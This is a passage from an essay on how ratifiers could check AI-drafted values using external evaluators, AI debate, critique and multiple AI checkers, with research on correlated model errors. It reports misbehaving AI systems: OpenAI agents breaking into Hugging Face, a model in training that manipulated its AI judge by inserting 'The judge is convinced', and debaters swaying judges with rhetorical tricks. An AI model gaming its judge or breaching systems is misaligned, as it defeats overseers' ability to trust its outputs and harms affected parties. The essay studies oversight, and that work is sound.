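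In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive source code, training data and versions of a model from different stages of training, depending on what each study needs. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff the evaluators can speak to and can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, but thinks the evaluators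 are credible and the investigations valuable, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to allow them.

Even limited access can improve a review. When METR assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Reviewers can also be short of time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the three outside investigators had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

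Evaluators' financial ties to the company they assess are another weak point. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays for the work and that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

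The evidence above is directly about AI companies. The experience of legislatures is indirect evidence, but it suggests that access which depends on the drafter's goodwill will be least reliable when the findings are most unwelcome. Even GAO has had trouble enforcing its legal right to records, and METR and Apollo Research have only agreements with the companies. Their freedom to tell the public what they could not see is therefore valuable, because the public can at least learn that a company refused access.

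The evaluators' assignments also cover only part of what ratifiers would need. Evaluators examine whether models are dangerous, whether models behave as their developers intend, and whether anyone would notice if they did not. They are not asked to find out whether the public would endorse those intentions or what else the developers could have chosen. They could discover that a model ignores the clause about earlier wishes in one case out of 50, but they would have no reason to ask whether patients had wanted the clause.

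## Could other AI systems serve as the ratifiers' analysts?

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used AI agents because they had too much to read, and people voting on AI-drafted values would have the same problem. An auditor checking the clause about dementia would read 200 of the 1,440 favourable answers, while an AI system could read all of them, pick out the people who wanted earlier wishes to prevail, and then do the same for the next hundred clauses.

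The drafter's ability is another reason to use AI. If the drafter defends a clause with statistics that no available expert can follow, perhaps only another AI system could find a mistake in them. That system might then have to do the job that Senator Bartlett wanted Congress to hire an independent scientist to do.

The checker might not need to be as capable as the drafter, though. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that smaller, openly available models came close to the leading ones at checking proofs once they had a well-designed set of specialised prompts. Most of their earlier failures came from using the wrong checking strategy, not from a lack of mathematical ability. This is encouraging, but people don't agree on what makes a clause on dementia right the way mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid.

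### Tools for Congress's own analysts

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes using AI to build a "scrutable state", whose decisions outsiders can understand well enough to challenge. An AI system would read the whole record behind each major federal rule, and congressional staff could ask it in ordinary language which assumptions drive a cost estimate or which alternatives the department ignored. They might learn that the benefits exceed the costs only if the department values a life at a certain sum, and then have the system recalculate with a different sum.

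He suggests that GAO, CRS and CBO could build and maintain such tools, and that a revived OTA could analyse the AI systems that departments use. He thinks existing technology could support a basic version, after testing in each field.

Caputo is more cautious about decisions that depend on values, such as how to balance a drug's safety against patients' access to it. An AI that claimed to settle them would be "values laundering", or hiding a moral choice behind apparent neutrality, much as Sclove thought OTA sometimes did. Caputo would have the system show who wins and loses under each option and leave the choice to democratic institutions. The same limit would suit an AI analyst of the dementia clause.

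He also warns that whoever runs such a tool can slant its answers without lying, by stressing a plan's benefits and describing the alternatives unfavorably. Ratifiers therefore have good reason not to rely on a chatbot supplied by the drafter to explain the draft.

### A trial on 1,000 bills

CRS has tested AI on a simpler task, summarising bills. In June 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, told the House Administration Committee that the service had tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for more specialised, confidential models and five data scientists and developers.

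This is a poor result for a fairly easy task, since most of what a summary needs is in the bill. But it is weak evidence about what current systems can do. FedScoop does not name the models or give separate results for each. Some were probably badly out of date by the time Donfried spoke, and a recent model could have done much better than the low overall figure.

It also matters how CRS applied its standards. If a summary had to meet all four without editing, many first drafts by human analysts might fail too, and a draft that needs two corrections can still save time. CRS may also use "objectivity" in a special sense. First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* quotes Kevin Kosar, a former CRS employee, as saying that for a time analysts were not allowed to end a report with a section called "conclusion". A tool that met that standard perfectly would not give ratifiers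 the judgment they lack.

CRS planned to test ChatGPT, Claude and products from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity in fiscal year 2027. It would learn more if reviewers also assessed human drafts in the same way, without knowing who had written each draft. The choice of supplier may not matter much for bill summaries, but it would matter for checking AI-drafted values. If Claude helped write a set of principles and the ratifiers then used Claude to check them, they would be relying on the drafter to review its own work.

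### Two AI systems and a judge

Ratifiers who can't tell whether an AI analyst is right could have a second AI argue against it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, responding to each other, and a less expert judge picks the winner. Developers can use the judge's verdicts to train the systems.

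In a debate about the dementia clause, one system would defend the claim that 72 percent of people supported it. The other would have a strong incentive to quote people who said that earlier wishes should count but not decide the matter. The judge could read those quotations without reading all 2,000 answers.

Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In Krishna and Morgan's model, two experts with opposed biases could reveal the whole truth, but the decision-maker reasoned perfectly. Experiments before 2025 had mixed results. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

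In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar questions in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, the false one half the time, and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

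The improvement is evidence for debate, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The published percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people and the adviser group about 80. With groups that small, the 9-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. Two experiments on different subjects suggest that hearing both sides is better than hearing one, although the benefit is modest.

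Carro and colleagues got their best results by combining several people's separate verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve the results. If this holds more widely, a support agency should have several analysts judge a debate separately and count their votes before they talk.

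The results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72 to 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that could be chance, and it was still right far more often than the human judges. It probably knew many of the answers already, which an AI analyst checking a more capable drafter might not. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold false beliefs about the subjects, its accuracy was 13 percent before debate and 8 percent after. Debate may therefore do little for an AI judge that already shares the drafter's mistakes.

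### When the judge falls for a trick

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style could sway human judges. They gave 369 people debates about four detective stories. In each debate, two AIs had the same evidence, but one accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding, unnecessary jargon, a logical fallacy or repeated appeals to an early impression.

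The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified which side had used a trick, and those who did were less likely to vote for that side. Ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model. But nobody had tailored the tricks to a particular judge, which a capable drafter might learn to do.

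Overall, the judges did little better than chance. They were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Speaking order may explain the difference, but the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier to judge.

Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others, which suggests that pointing people to evidence might help. The difference may instead arise because careful people both notice evidence and judge well. Still, it would take little effort to make each debater quote the survey answer or document behind every claim.

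### Finding flaws instead of taking sides

In a related method, critique, one AI looks for flaws in another's answer without having to defend one of its own. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training runs that used an AI judge's approval as the reward. When a system called Alice answered alone, it learned to manipulate the judge by adding comments such as "The judge is convinced", among other methods. In other runs a second system, Bob, criticised Alice's answer, and in some of those Alice could reply.

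The reply mattered most when the researchers weakened the judge. With the reply, training with the weak judge produced answers almost as accurate as training with a normal judge who heard only Bob's criticism. But the weak judge's verdicts still became less reliable as training continued, and Bob easily swayed that judge. Because a critic can mislead ratifiers too, those who rely on one should let the drafter answer.

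*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also gives reason for hope about critics, but it cites a less hopeful finding. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. Debate did best for a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. If that pattern holds outside the games, debate will help ratifiers less as the drafter becomes more capable and they need more help.

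### Why two models may not be two opinions

A second expert may add nothing, either because it shares the first one's bias, as in Krishna and Morgan's model, or because it makes the same honest mistakes. AI models are prone to making the same mistakes because their makers train them on much of the same text and sometimes build one model from another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

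Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models and showed that it can distort an AI judge's verdicts. When one of Alibaba's Qwen models acted as judge, it marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of those from a model made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which has an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and Meta's scored 51 percent. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

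Both studies used models that are now old, but newer work supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but a vote could not identify which model was right.

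*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula estimates the number of independent votes by dividing the number of judges by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other judges. For this panel, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

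Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, even for sentences on which people often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different kind of task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

Correlated errors make a second check less effective. Suppose a drafter judges whether each of 1,000 claims is true or false and gets 100 wrong. A checker judges the same claims without seeing the drafter's answers and also gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 10 claims, so comparing their answers will expose 90 of the drafter's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both will be wrong about 45 claims (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045), and the comparison will expose only 55.

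| Number of AI checkers | Drafter's errors that all of them miss, if errors are independent | Errors that all of them miss, with a correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One | 10 | 45 |
| Two | 1 | 27 |
| Three | Almost none | 19 |

The last two rows assume that some claims are harder than others for every system, and that the difficulty follows a beta distribution. The models in Kohli's study were wrong about a third of the time, so the correlation on easier claims may differ.

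Even with correlated errors, one checker exposes more than half the mistakes. Mixing models also helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another test, combining models gained less than half of the reliability expected if their errors were independent. According to the paper, a different company's name on a model is weak evidence that its errors are independent.

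Keeping the developers apart would not solve the whole problem either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. As *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recounts, the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance, probably because some inputs were hard for everyone.

These studies can measure shared errors only because their questions have an answer key, which moral questions lack. If the AI that drafted the values and the AI that checked them both overlooked the interests of patients who can no longer explain themselves, their agreement would look just like confirmation that the draft was sound.

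### Work for the human staff

Human analysts would still have to choose the questions. An AI that is asked whether the dementia clause follows from 2,000 survey answers may not check whether the survey reached anyone who cares for a patient with dementia. If the drafting AI or its maker chose what the AI analysts examined, it could avoid awkward questions, much as chairmen who favored the super collider spared it a study by OTA.

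Staff would also have to test the tools on the kind of work the tools will do. They could plant 50 errors in a practice draft, some of fact and some of omission, and count how many each system finds. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* similarly proposes that hospitals measure how far an AI's errors overlap with their doctors' errors before adopting it.

An AI analyst should also record its own view of a question before it sees the drafter's answer, and only then criticise the draft. In 58 cases from a medical trial cited in *Confirmation bias* (2025), an AI model repeated every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48 percent of the time when it answered after the doctor, but only 3 percent of the time when it answered first. The paper also warns that judges are more likely to defer to a system when they think it knows more than they do, so people need a similar rule.

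In the example with one checker, the two systems would disagree about 110 claims, and each would be wrong about 55 of them. Human staff would have to settle these disagreements, which is much less work than checking all 1,000 claims. They should also examine some of the 890 claims on which the systems agree, because both systems are wrong about 45 of them. A random sample of 100 would contain about five of those errors, enough to alert the staff that the two systems share a weakness.

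Finally, somebody has to answer to the ratifiers for the analysis. Congress can question CBO's director about a bad estimate and dismiss him. An AI model can produce an explanation on request, but it has no job to lose if the explanation is wrong. FedScoop reports that an amendment summary from Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it, so probably nobody had read it carefully. A named analyst should therefore sign each finding that goes to the ratifiers and state which parts a person has checked.
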